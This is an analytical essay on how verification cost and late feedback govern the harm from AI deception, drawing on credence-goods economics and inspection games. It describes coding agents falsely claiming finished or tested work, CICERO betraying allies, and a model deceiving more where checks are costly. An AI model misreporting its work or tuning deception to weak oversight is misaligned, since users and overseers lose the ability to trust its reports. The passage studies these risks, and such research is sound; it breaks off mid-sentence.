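# Verification cost and the danger of AI deception

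## What counts as deception, as a check and as feedback?

Deception by an AI system is behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in people and serves some end other than telling the truth. Researchers have documented it in game-playing programs that bluff and betray their allies, chatbots that agree with whatever their user already thinks, and coding assistants that claim to have finished work they haven't. The damage depends on both how often this happens and how long the false belief lasts. A false statement does little harm if a user catches it within a minute, but it can do a great deal if a company builds on it for two years. Judging where AI deception is dangerous therefore requires knowing how a system behaves and what its users can find out about its output, how soon, and with how much effort or money. Economists have studied similar questions about car repair, surgery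 and canned fish since the 1970s.

### Deception without intent

Traditionally, lying means saying something you believe is false because you intend your listener to believe it. To apply this definition to a language model, we would first have to settle whether the model believes or intends anything, and both questions are disputed. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2023) avoids them by saying that a system deceives when it regularly causes people to hold false beliefs and this pattern promotes some outcome other than truth, such as winning a game or pleasing a user.

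Their leading case is CICERO, a program that Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals. Playing France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England believed the promise, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. We can classify this as deception without a theory of machine minds, because the promise makes sense as a way of winning but not as a description of what CICERO was about to do.

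Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have beliefs and goals, and Park and colleagues review the positions in an appendix. Many current systems probably have them if beliefs and goals are whatever best explains a pattern of behaviour, but the question is open if they require a special kind of inner representation. Some critics hold that a language model only plays roles, in which case it can learn to play deceptive ones. Others hold that it merely predicts the next word without understanding it, but its predictions still leave readers with true or false beliefs. A user who relies on a false output suffers the same loss on all four views, which is reason enough to leave intent open when the question is about harm.

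A lie detector that compares a model's outputs with its internal states needs a belief-based notion of deception. Anthropic's work on lie detection studies models that generate statements "they believe to be false", and counts a model as honest if its text is truthful to the best of its own knowledge. But this notion can leave out sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, because a sycophantic system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. A later survey, *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls* (2025), also does not require intention, but it does require the person deceived to then act in a way that benefits the system. The broader definition suits the present question better, since a user loses just as much when the system gains nothing.

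### Honest error

Suppose a user asks a model how many entries in a long customer list lack a postcode. The model loses count and answers 212, when the right number is 219. It would have lost count even if the user had said she would recount them herself, and next time its answer may be too high. This is an honest error, meaning a false output that does not depend on whether anyone is likely to notice it.

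Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs commands on its own, reports that all the tests pass when it never ran them. (Tests are small programs that run a piece of code and compare the result with the expected one.) The false report makes the work look ready to accept, but it would not mislead a user who was watching the screen.

Something close to the second case occurs in practice. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with logs of what the agents had done. The logs contradicted nine reports, and in all nine the agent claimed that the work was complete. In another 21 reports, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and the logs contradicted none of them. In at least four of the nine, the agent said that some code worked, or that it had verified the code, although the final version of that code had never run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance,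 vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run. Slips like miscounting should appear in both groups of reports, but these errors appeared only where the agent claimed the work was complete. Still, nine is a small number, and an agent that kept poor track of what it had run and habitually wrote cheerful summaries might produce the same reports. If deception is defined by its effects, though, that habit is itself a form of deception when it regularly misleads people.

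Deception requires a false belief, however, so finding it means comparing what the agent did with what it told the user. In *Truthgate* (2026), a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, worked on programming tasks that an added, contradictory test had made impossible. When the instructions did not forbid editing the tests, a label based only on the logged actions marked nine runs as false claims of completion. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and said so in its report, so a user who read the report would have known about the edit. The agent never hid a failure in 36 such runs, which puts the true rate for this one model and set-up below about 8 per cent.

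The comparison often does not settle whether an agent was deceptive. Another agent in *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, but its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four regressions (drops in performance) that it had recorded for the version it delivered. The omission makes the result look better, but both it and the wrong scores may be mistakes. The neutral term for such cases is "misleading output", meaning an output that leaves its user with a false belief, whether through deception or honest error.

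Much of the evidence on coding agents is about misleading outputs in this sense. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), for example, defines unfaithful reporting as false or unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results, whatever the cause. It starts from cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or baseless. This is a sensible way to find clear examples, but it finds only claims that a user doubted.

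Another borderline case is a model repeating a common misconception, such as that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. Park and colleagues count this as deception because training rewarded the model for resembling human text and not for being right. Many readers would call it an honest error, and so would anyone applying the noticing test if the model gives everyone the same wrong answer. But the survey also cites a finding by Ethan Perez and colleagues that models gave more of these wrong answers to users who appeared less educated, and it is hard to call a falsehood an honest error when it varies with its audience in this way.

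### What a check costs

Verification cost is the time, money and expertise it takes to establish, to a stated level of confidence, that an output is what it claims to be. Production cost is what the user would have to spend to do the task without the AI. Dividing one by the other gives the cost ratio:

cost ratio = verification cost ÷ production cost

At a ratio of 0.05, a user can check everything and still keep 95 per cent of the labour the AI saved, ignoring the cost of the AI itself. At a ratio of 1, a full check takes as much labour as the AI saved, so the user might as well have done the work themselves.

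The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives examples that cover the range. A sudoku takes a long time to solve, because one has to try many candidates, but anyone can confirm a filled-in grid by reading along its rows, columns and boxes. The sum of two 900-digit numbers is different: the obvious way to check it is to add the numbers again, so the ratio is about 1. Wei puts some data-processing programs in the same place, since following another person's code can take as long as writing one's own. And an essay may take longer to fact-check than to write, which puts the ratio above 1. (Wei's own interest is in training, where he argues that AI learns most easily what is easy to verify.)

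The essay is quick to write only if the writer does not check that each statement is true. A user who would have looked up every fact while writing has a much higher production cost, so her ratio falls back towards 1. The ratio is meaningful only when both costs are for work of the same standard.

Checking can take a lot of effort even when the ratio is small, and very little when the ratio is 1. A computer can do or check the 900-digit sum in an instant, so the ratio is still 1, but nobody would call the task hard to verify. The ratio shows whether checking defeats the purpose of delegating, while the total effort required determines whether the user can manage the check at all.

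The effort needed to produce or check an output also depends on who does the work and what has been prepared. A bilingual editor can check a translation from Japanese against the original in a fraction of the time she would need to translate it. A client who reads no Japanese has to hire someone, and if the only person available insists on translating the text afresh, the client pays for the job twice. Preparation can make checking easier. Wei points out that an answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does nearly the same for code that would be tedious to read. Somebody has to write the key or the tests first, which is worth the effort when there are many outputs to check.

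The required confidence can matter even more. Suppose an essay contains 100 factual statements, five of them false. A reader who checks ten at random has about a 42 per cent chance of finding at least one false statement. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, she must check 45, and to be certain of finding all five, she may have to check all 100. The amount of checking needed therefore depends on how sure the user has to be, and someone reading a drug-dosing table needs to be surer than someone reading a holiday itinerary.

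### When the truth arrives

A check is something a user does, normally before she acts on an output, and she can choose how much effort to put into it. Feedback arrives after she acts, if at all, and she can often do little to speed it up. Feedback delay is the time between acting on an output and learning whether it was right. The ground truth is the fact or outcome that settles whether it was right.

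How easily a claim can be checked often doesn't match how soon feedback on it arrives. An amateur has no practical way to verify tomorrow's weather forecast tonight, but by tomorrow evening she knows whether it was right. An engineer can recheck the load calculation for a bridge in an afternoon, but if nobody does, a mistake in it may go unnoticed for thirty years. In other cases, the only thorough check is to try the thing out and wait for the result. Wei's example is a novel diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose and years to test on a population.

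Sometimes feedback never comes. Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, observes that brake shoes a mechanic has replaced too early work just as well as if the old ones had been faulty. The car stops when the driver brakes, but she can't learn from this whether she needed the repair. Feedback in the sense that matters here has to bear on the claim the user relied on, and a good result on something else is easily mistaken for it.

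### Search, experience and credence

Economists sorted products along similar lines half a century ago. Phillip Nelson distinguished search qualities from experience qualities in 1970, and *Advertising as Information* (Nelson, 1974) restated the distinction. Buyers can determine search qualities by inspection before they pay, as with the style of a dress. They can determine experience qualities only after purchase, as with the taste of a brand of canned tuna. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence qualities, which "cannot be evaluated in normal use" (quoted in *Contesting Fake News*, Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer, 2023). Its example is the removal of an appendix. The patient recovers either way, but the operation was right only if the organ was diseased, which takes further, costly information to establish.

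A credence good is one whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) distinguishes two readings of this idea. In the first, the buyer can tell how well the product serves her but not whether it was the one she needed. A driver with new brake shoes is in this position, which gives mechanics an opening for fraud, as it does doctors. In the second, the quality itself remains hard to judge after purchase. For example, someone who buys a tin of tuna cannot easily find out whether the crew used dolphin-friendly methods, but she can judge the taste by eating it. The division therefore applies to qualities more than to whole products. AI outputs are mixed in the same way. A user can see at once whether a research summary is the length she asked for, but if it includes a claim that the model read all forty documents,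 she may never know whether that is true.

Nelson also inferred from this division that a seller gains little by misdescribing a dress that the customer will inspect before paying. The seller can still exaggerate a little, because the customer must travel to the shop to find out, but Nelson held that exaggeration is profitable only up to the cost of her trip. This is already an argument about verification cost, since a seller has more room for falsehood when checking costs the buyer more. For experience qualities, the buyer's main protection is that she need not buy again, and this protects her only as fast as she can learn from using the product. *Regulation of Information and Advertising* (Rubin, 2008) lists among the conclusions of this literature that deception is "most likely and most harmful for credence goods".

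Similarly, the claim about AI is that deception does most harm where checking an output takes nearly as much effort as doing the work without the AI, or where people learn the truth about the output late. Where checking is easy and outcomes are soon known, an equally deceptive system with as much at stake should do far less harm.

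## Why would deception do more harm where checking costs nearly as much as doing the work?

The argument has two premises. The first is that people check less when checking takes more effort, so more false outputs get past them. The second is that deception, unlike honest error, is more common where checks are weak. If both are true, undetected harm rises with the effort that checking takes, and harm from deception rises faster than harm from honest error.

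Suppose that each false output a user acts on costs her $20,000, and that she catches nine in ten when she checks. If a system makes honest errors in 2 per cent of its outputs whether or not she checks, her average loss per output is $40 with checks and $400 without. A deceptive system might mislead in 2 per cent of outputs where users check and 20 per cent where they don't, which raises the average loss from $40 to $4,000. Going without checks therefore multiplies the loss from honest error by ten and the loss from deception by a hundred, because the deceptive system also produces more false outputs where users don't check.

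The people who grade a model's answers during training may catch false claims about easily checked work and miss them elsewhere. Training would then discourage only the false claims that are easy to check, so a model could learn to deceive where checking is hard without plotting against its users. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have learned this pattern, but much of the first premise follows from simple accounting.

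### Three ways to get the work done

A user who needs a piece of work can do it herself, delegate it to an AI and check the result, or delegate it and use the result unchecked. Suppose doing it herself costs $1,000 and always gives a correct result, an AI draft costs $10, and acting on a wrong result costs $20,000. A check catches 90 per cent of misleading drafts, and she redoes by hand any that she catches. She believes that 2 per cent of drafts are misleading.

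If she delegates without checking, her expected cost is $10 plus 2 per cent of $20,000, or $410. If she checks, she pays $10 for the draft plus the price of the check. In the 2 per cent of cases where the draft is misleading, she also has a 90 per cent chance of paying $1,000 to redo it and a 10 per cent chance of losing $20,000. These possible losses average $58 per task, so her expected total is $68 plus the price of the check.

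| Expected cost per task | $100 check, 2% misleading | $100 check, 20% misleading | $900 check, 2% misleading | $900 check, 20% misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Delegate and check | $168 | $690 | $968 | $1,490 |
| Delegate unchecked | $410 | $4,010 | $410 | $4,010 |

If checking costs $100, the user should check. If it costs $900, she should skip it, because $410 is less than both $968 and $1,000. Neither choice is careless, given what she believes.

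But her belief may be wrong. If 20 per cent of drafts are really misleading, the user with the $100 check pays $690, which is four times what she expected but still the cheapest of her three options. The user with the $900 check pays $4,010 for work she could have done herself for $1,000. The system is equally deceptive in both cases, but the cheap check keeps the first user's mistake about the system from leading her into a bad decision.

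### When the worker and the employer want different things

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give a general model of this choice. A worker decides whether to delegate a task and how much effort to put into verifying the result. More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. One form they use for the chance of detection is 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the effort and α measures how good the worker is at catching the AI's errors. A worker who catches an error redoes the task by hand. The net gain from verifying, which they call the verification surplus, is:

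surplus = AI error rate × chance of detection × (stakes × worker's own success rate − cost of redoing) − cost of verifying

The stakes here are the worker's benefit from success plus her loss from failure. With the numbers above, the surplus is 2% × 90% × ($20,000 − $1,000), or $342, minus the price of the check. It is positive for a $100 check and negative for a $900 one.

Huang and colleagues prove that the worker's best choice always falls into one of three regimes: manual work, verified delegation or pure delegation. For any given amount of verification, her payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks she delegates, so she does best by delegating all of them or none. The switches between regimes can therefore be abrupt, and a small change in her skill or the AI's can move her from doing everything herself to delegating everything without checking. In one of their extensions, a convex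 cost of delegating, which rises faster the more she delegates, smooths this transition.

An experiment on AI reviewers found a similar jump in checking. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had a model check briefs that another model had drafted from company filings, and gave it explicit costs and a stated error rate for the drafter. The reviewer checked more when the stated error rate was higher, but it checked either everything or nothing, switching near the point where checking broke even. When the drafter's error rate was understated tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment tested one model following a prompt, so it is weak evidence of how people behave, but it does show how checking changes when a reviewer weighs the costs against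 the stated error rate.

The more important addition in Huang and colleagues' model is that the worker may not bear the whole loss. Suppose an employee faces the $100 check, but only $2,000 of the $20,000 loss would fall on her, perhaps as a missed bonus. Her expected cost is $50 if she delegates without checking and $132 if she checks, so she skips the check even though it costs only a tenth as much as the work. Her employer would want her to check, because the full expected cost is $410 without the check and $168 with it.

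Workers who are poor at verifying can therefore produce worse results with an AI than without one, even though they choose sensibly. A better AI can make this more common, because it leads more weak verifiers to stop doing the work themselves. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more, so quality falls in a wider range of cases.

Huang and colleagues illustrate how to fit the model to data with one radiologist's readings of 38 cases. Working alone, the radiologist matched the expert diagnosis on all 14 conditions in 44.7 per cent of cases, and the AI alone did so in 36.8 per cent. Together they matched it in 39.5 per cent, and the radiologist took about a third less time than when working alone. Huang and colleagues infer that verification took about 62 per cent as long as an unaided reading and caught 9 per cent of the AI's errors. They present this as a way to set the model's parameters,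 not as a test of the model, and the sample is small. Still, in this example checking uses up most of the time the AI could save and gives little protection against its errors.

### Cost against stakes

An obvious objection is that the cost ratio is the wrong quantity, because whether a check is worth doing depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. In the example, a check is worth up to $342, and almost all of that value comes from the $20,000 at risk. Production cost matters only because the draft has to be redone if the check finds an error. If the possible loss were $200,000, a check would be worth more than $3,500, and even the $900 check would cost far less than trusting the draft.

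In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a study of how people describe their own use of chatbots, one participant reported being more likely to verify an answer when an error would have a greater impact.

The objection is right about the choice between checking and not checking. But the user can also do the work herself, and at a loss of $200,000 she would. That would cost her $1,000, compared with $1,328 for delegating with the $900 check and $4,010 for delegating without it. As the stakes rise, she goes from delegating without checking to not using the AI, and checking is never her cheapest option.

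For a given price of the check, we can ask whether any error rate would make checked delegation the best of the three options. The rate has to be high enough that checking beats trusting, yet low enough that delegating beats doing the work. Both conditions can hold only if:

verification cost < detection rate × (production cost − draft cost) × (1 − production cost ÷ loss)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.9 × $990 × 0.95, or about $846. If a check costs more than that, delegating and checking is not worthwhile at any error rate. Raising the loss to $200,000 moves the limit only to about $886, and no loss can raise it above $891. So whether checked delegation is ever worthwhile depends on the cost ratio, while the stakes determine only whether to check a draft the user is going to use.

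In real work, the ratio is often well below these limits but far from zero. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, includes a workflow in which an expert reviews each AI output and fixes the ones that fail. Lijo calculates that review time alone would limit the speed-up from GPT-5 to 3.6 times even if every draft passed, which implies a ratio of about 0.28. Including the time the expert spent redoing failed outputs, the actual speed-up was between 1.12 and 1.39 times. OpenAI announced that frontier models were roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure excludes the time spent on review and repairs.

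Participants interviewed for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026) treated AI outputs as wrong until they had checked them. Some used the tool less, even for tasks it could do, because checking took too much effort.

A high cost ratio makes deception dangerous only for users who still delegate. A user who does the work herself loses the benefit of the AI but is in no danger from it. In the example, delegating without checking looks better to a user than doing the work herself as long as she believes that fewer than 4.95 per cent of drafts are misleading. She is harmed if she delegates on that belief and the true share is higher.

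### A deceiver that responds to checks

The example assumes that the system misleads at the same rate whatever the user does. A standard model in game theory, the inspection game, drops that assumption. Game theorists developed it from the 1960s onwards for arms control, where one country might secretly break a treaty and the other could carry out only a limited number of inspections. Later work applied it to tax, auditing and crime. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) sets out the basic version.

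In the AI version of the game, a user can check an output at cost c, and a system can deceive or be honest. Checking always reveals whether the system deceived. If the system deceives and the user doesn't check, she loses L and the system gains g. If it deceives and she checks, she loses only c and the system incurs a penalty f. An honest system gains and loses nothing. Neither player sees the other's choice in advance.

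If c is less than L, no fixed pair of choices is stable. The system would be honest if the user always checked, which would make checking a waste, but if she never checked, it would always deceive and checking would become worthwhile. In the only equilibrium, each chooses at random, with probabilities that give the other no reason to change.

Let x be the probability that the system deceives. Checking costs the user c, and not checking costs her xL on average. She is willing to do sometimes one and sometimes the other only if these are equal, so:

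x = c/L

Let p be the probability that she checks. The system's expected gain is (1 − p)g − pf if it deceives and zero if it is honest. These are equal when p = g/(g + f).

If c is less than L, the user's expected cost is c, whether or not she checks on a given occasion. If c is greater than L, checking is never worthwhile, the system always deceives, and she loses L each time. Her expected cost is therefore the smaller of c and L.

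With a $20,000 loss, the deception rate is 0.5 per cent when a check costs $100 and 4.5 per cent when it costs $900. How often the user checks, however, depends only on what the system gains and loses. If g and f are equal, she checks half the time at either price, and the average loss from undetected deception rises from $50 to $450 per output. More expensive checks therefore lead to more deception even though she checks just as often, so in this game the conclusion doesn't depend on the first premise.

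Doubling the stakes, L, halves the deception rate, so her expected cost is still c. Compared with doing the work by hand, delegating saves her $1,000 − $10 − c, which is $890 with the cheap check and $90 with the expensive one. If the deceiver responds to checks and L is larger than c, the saving depends on the cost ratio and hardly at all on the stakes.

Oddly, a larger penalty f lowers the probability of checking but doesn't change the deception rate, because less checking provides the same deterrent when the penalty is larger. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit George Tsebelis with this result for crime, where harsher sentences change how often the police enforce the law but not how often people break it.

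Lijo arrives at nearly the same ratio using a model with no deceiver. His worker knows the AI's true error rate and chooses how long to search each draft for a mistake. If she chooses well, mistakes get through at a rate equal to the average time it takes to find one, divided by the loss it causes minus the time needed to repair it. If a mistake takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and loses 600 minutes if it gets through, the rate is about 0.85 per cent. Until the AI's own error rate falls below that and checking stops being worthwhile, a more accurate AI saves her time but doesn't reduce the errors in the finished work. Faster checking reduces both honest errors and deceptive ones.

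The result c/L rests on assumptions that present models meet only in part.

- The deceiver knows how often it faces a check and adjusts. A deployed model usually has no record of how often a particular user checks, and training fixed most of its habits before she ever used it. Training might do the adjusting instead. Kolokoltsov and colleagues also study a version in which nobody calculates anything and people simply copy strategies that have worked for others. Reinforcement learning similarly strengthens whatever earned a reward. But in that case the deception rate reflects how carefully graders checked during training, which the user doesn't control.
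- Getting caught is costly. A user who catches a false claim normally just asks for a correction, and the model loses nothing. If f is zero, only checking every output removes the incentive to deceive. The developer may penalise the behaviour in later training, but only if it hears about it.
- The check is perfect, and a caught deception costs nothing to put right. Neither is true in most work, but relaxing them makes little difference. If the user has to redo a caught output for $1,000, the deception rates become 0.53 and 4.7 per cent. With a check that catches 90 per cent, they rise by a ninth, provided that the penalty is more than a ninth of the gain.
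- The user knows the payoffs and can work out the deception rate. Real users often misjudge it. This failure matters most, because in the game she never pays more than the price of a check, while the user who wrongly believed in a 2 per cent rate paid $4,010.
- The user cannot commit herself to a checking policy. A company can. If it binds itself to check a random share of outputs slightly above g/(g + f), deception no longer pays and the system is honest throughout, at an average cost below c. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) has a similar result for inspections spread over many periods, where the inspected party obeys the rules as long as inspections remain. This helps only against a deceiver that responds to the policy.

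The first two assumptions mostly fail in deployment, so we should not expect a current model to deceive at a rate of c/L. The fixed-rate example is closer to what users face day to day. The game is more useful for describing what training could produce if graders check some kinds of work much less than others.

### Do people check less when checking is harder?

The accounting shows when people should skip a check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond in practice to the effort a check takes. The study gave 731 online participants mazes with four possible exits each, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was right about 80 per cent of the time. The researchers measured overreliance, meaning how often people accepted a wrong suggestion.

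When participants saw only the suggested exit, they had to solve the maze to check it, so checking took about as much effort as solving at every level of difficulty. They overrelied on the suggestions more in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. This suggests that the total effort of checking matters even when its ratio to the effort of solving stays the same.

Other participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. A wrong path went through a wall, so they could check it by following the line. The highlighting reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares. As the researchers had predicted, it made no difference on the smallest, which were easy to solve anyway. They had also predicted a reduction on the middle size but did not find one.

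The cleanest test of how the difficulty of checking affects overreliance compared the highlighted path with the same path written as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The maze was equally hard to solve in both cases, but the written directions were harder to check. Participants who got them overrelied more, on both medium and large mazes, and did no better than those who got no explanation. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong answer.

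Stakes mattered as well. When a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one, participants accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues use these results to explain why explanations did not reduce overreliance in earlier studies. They argue that reading the explanations in those studies took about as much effort as doing the task, so people had little reason to read them. The experiments are good evidence that the effort a check takes affects whether people do it, at least when they can see what the check involves. But solving a maze takes no expertise, and every wrong path visibly crossed a wall. A deceptive explanation would conceal the flaw, so checking it would take more effort.

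More recent studies of explanations from language models have had less encouraging results. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested people who had no means of verifying the AI's solution. Showing them the model's reasoning, or an explanation written afterwards, made them more likely to accept its answers, right or wrong. Only an explanation that argued both for and against the answer helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), a model's explanations increased reliance on answers the AI had synthesised, possibly because people took the easy answer when validating it was hard.

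Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people a model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were correct, but only 5.3 points, and not statistically significant, where they were wrong. Participants mostly adopted good answers and did not get much better at rejecting bad ones. This fits the maze results, where an explanation helped only if it made an error easier to find, but it also means that explanations often don't make errors easier to find.

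The evidence on stakes is also weaker than the accounting suggests. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions on which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. They asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions and got 16 per cent right, while those with no money at stake asked on 5.27 and got 11 per cent right. People without access to the AI got 27 or 28 per cent right. So stakes made people more cautious, as the accounting predicts, but they still got far fewer answers right than people without the AI. The amounts were small, and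 the experiment did not vary how hard the advice was to check.

People may also stop checking for reasons unrelated to cost. One is automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when checking is easy. Another is the example of colleagues. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When they could see others using the AI unchecked, and this made it seem normal, a measure of harmful unchecked use rose from about 0.30 to 0.51, even though the cost of verifying had not risen. The simulation shows only that this could happen. If it does, verification cost will explain less of how often people check than the mazes suggest.

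### Learning the true rate

In the film experiment that measured confidence, people with access to the AI rated their confidence at about 76 on average and gave the right answer 10 per cent of the time. People without it rated their confidence at 30 and were right 28 per cent of the time. The damage in the worked example came from the belief that the error rate was 2 per cent, and a user as overconfident as the people with the AI will hold that belief for much too long.

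The user with the $900 check could find out the true rate by checking a sample of outputs, but the cost of doing so rises with the cost of each check. Lijo applies a standard statistical rule that to be 95 per cent confident a system's error rate is below some threshold, one has to check about three divided by that threshold outputs and find no errors. For unchecked delegation to beat doing the work herself, she needs a rate below 4.95 per cent. Confirming that takes about 60 clean checks, even if the check misses nothing, and costs $54,000. If the system misleads her 20 per cent of the time, she would probably find out within the first few checks, but she has no reason to pay for even one while she believes the rate is 2 per cent. Unless something else makes her suspicious, she can learn that she is wrong only from what happens after she acts on the outputs.

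## What does late feedback add?

A user who never checks will still find out about some of the misleading outputs she acted on, because things go wrong. Her losses in the meantime depend on how long that takes. A delay also makes it harder to work out which output caused the damage, hold anyone responsible, and do better next time.

### Harm builds up before anyone knows

Suppose a company acts on 200 AI outputs a month without checking them, and 2 per cent, or four a month, are misleading. The company will stop using the system as soon as it learns that one output was misleading. If it learns this a week after acting on the output, it will have acted on about one more misleading output in the meantime. If it learns this after two years, it will have acted on 96 more. If each misleading output costs $20,000, the delay costs about $18,000 in the first case and $1.92 million in the second.

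The delay matters here only because the company would act on the news. If it changed nothing, it would lose $80,000 a month however soon it found out. Losses can also grow faster than the number of false outputs, because people base further decisions on them. A wrong sales forecast may lead a company to hire staff and sign a lease, so that by the second year it is paying for the forecast error, the extra staff and the lease.

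Records of workplace fraud show larger losses when detection takes longer. In *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a typical fraud lasted 12 months before detection. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, the accounting firm Porte Brown's summary of the study, gives a median loss of $40,000 for frauds caught within six months and $1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years. The second figure is 28 times the first. Stealing at a constant rate could produce that ratio if a typical fraud lasted three months in the first group and seven years in the second. But the delay may not explain the whole difference, because the groups contain different frauds, and a senior manager can probably steal more than a clerk and hide it for longer.

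Tips exposed 43 per cent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method. An AI system working alone has no colleague who might become suspicious and report it, so its misleading outputs could take longer to detect.

### The cause becomes hard to trace

When something goes wrong, the company may not know which output caused it. If the problem appears within a week, there are about 46 recent outputs to re-examine, which costs $4,600 at $100 each. If it appears after two years, there are 4,800 to re-examine, which costs $480,000.

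Other possible causes of failure also accumulate over time. Suppose that a misleading report always makes a project fail, and that 2 per cent of reports are misleading. If only 1 per cent of the other projects fail within the first week, about two thirds of early failures involve a misleading report. If 10 per cent of the other projects fail over two years, the share drops to about one in six. A manager would then be right to suspect that something other than the report caused a failure, so a deceptive system would usually escape blame.

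People may also blame the wrong cause. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026), participants worked with one AI for defence and another for offence, and saw how well they had done only after a sequence of linked decisions. After a bad result, people who had used the offence early were more likely to change its timing than people who had used it late. The study interprets this as biased blame, which arises because it is hard to link a late result to one of several decisions. The same pattern could arise if losing made people more cautious, since holding back the offence is less risky.

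### Penalties lose force

A penalty deters less if the person responsible may be gone before it arrives. If an adviser has a 30 per cent chance of leaving the firm each year, a penalty that takes two years to arrive has only a 49 per cent chance of reaching him. In the inspection game, with a gain and a penalty of equal size, the company would then have to check about two thirds of outputs to deter deception, instead of half.

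With an AI system, the penalty may never reach the model that misled the user. A developer can penalise a false claim only by training on it, so if the error is discovered after the model has been replaced, only a later model can learn from it. Even then, someone must have kept the original output, matched it with the result and sent both to the developer. The employee who skipped the check may also escape the penalty, because her manager sees the time saved this quarter but may not see the loss until the employee has changed jobs.

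### Users and systems learn too slowly

The user with the $900 check needed about 60 clean checks, costing $54,000, to confirm that unchecked delegation was worthwhile. Outcomes can give her the same information without any checking. At 200 cases a month, 60 cases take nine days, so if she learns each outcome within a week, she has her answer in just over two weeks. If outcomes take two years, she has no results until then, and the developer has probably changed the model in the meantime, so her evidence would be about a system she no longer uses.

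Late feedback can also mislead the system being trained. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) studied programs that learn from a person who marks each action as good or bad. Because the person takes time to respond, the program has moved on to other actions by the time the mark arrives. Existing methods could do worse with this feedback than without it if they treated each mark as a judgment of the latest action. A method that allowed for a range of possible delays learned successfully, even when its assumptions about the delay were wrong. The delays were short and the tasks were simple, but the result suggests that a learner can cope with late feedback as long as it can connect the feedback to roughly the right action.

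### When a few mistakes don't matter

Delayed feedback does little harm if no short run of mistakes matters much. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls such a situation "low-stakes". In it, people care very little about any small number of the AI system's decisions, but they do care about its average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

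Christiano also gives a more formal version. Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, k the number of decisions the system makes before its developers can retrain it on a given one, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with a system that does what people want, should grow no faster than:

ρ × k × √T

Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per decision shrinks over time. It halves whenever the number of decisions quadruples.

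The product ρk measures how much damage the system can do before it is corrected. For the company with 200 outputs a month and $20,000 at risk in each, it is about $0.9 million if correction takes a week and $96 million if it takes two years. Both figures are 50 times the losses calculated earlier because they are based on every output being misleading, rather than 2 per cent of them. This is a sensible precaution with a system that might behave well for months and then change when its circumstances change.

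The condition excludes any single decision that could be disastrous, such as one that causes immediate, irreversible harm. It also excludes systems that could quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, because nobody could then correct them. Christiano leaves these dangers out on purpose so that he can study how to find a good training objective separately from how to ensure that a system never fails catastrophically.

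Deception can still do harm when stakes are low. Retraining helps only if people can tell good decisions from bad ones after seeing the data. Christiano accepts that they often can't, because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. He therefore settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one according to the best available expectations, which may turn out to be wrong. He also imagines a world in which every big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Such a world could still gradually deteriorate if people did not understand what the AI was doing.

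The guarantee also applies to convex problems, where a learner that keeps reducing its loss reaches the best solution, but training a neural network is not convex. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect similar behaviour there but does not prove it.

### Counting delay as a cost of checking

Christiano keeps delay separate from the difficulty of judging an output. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, combine them. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do.) Their model compares two costs for every task in the economy:

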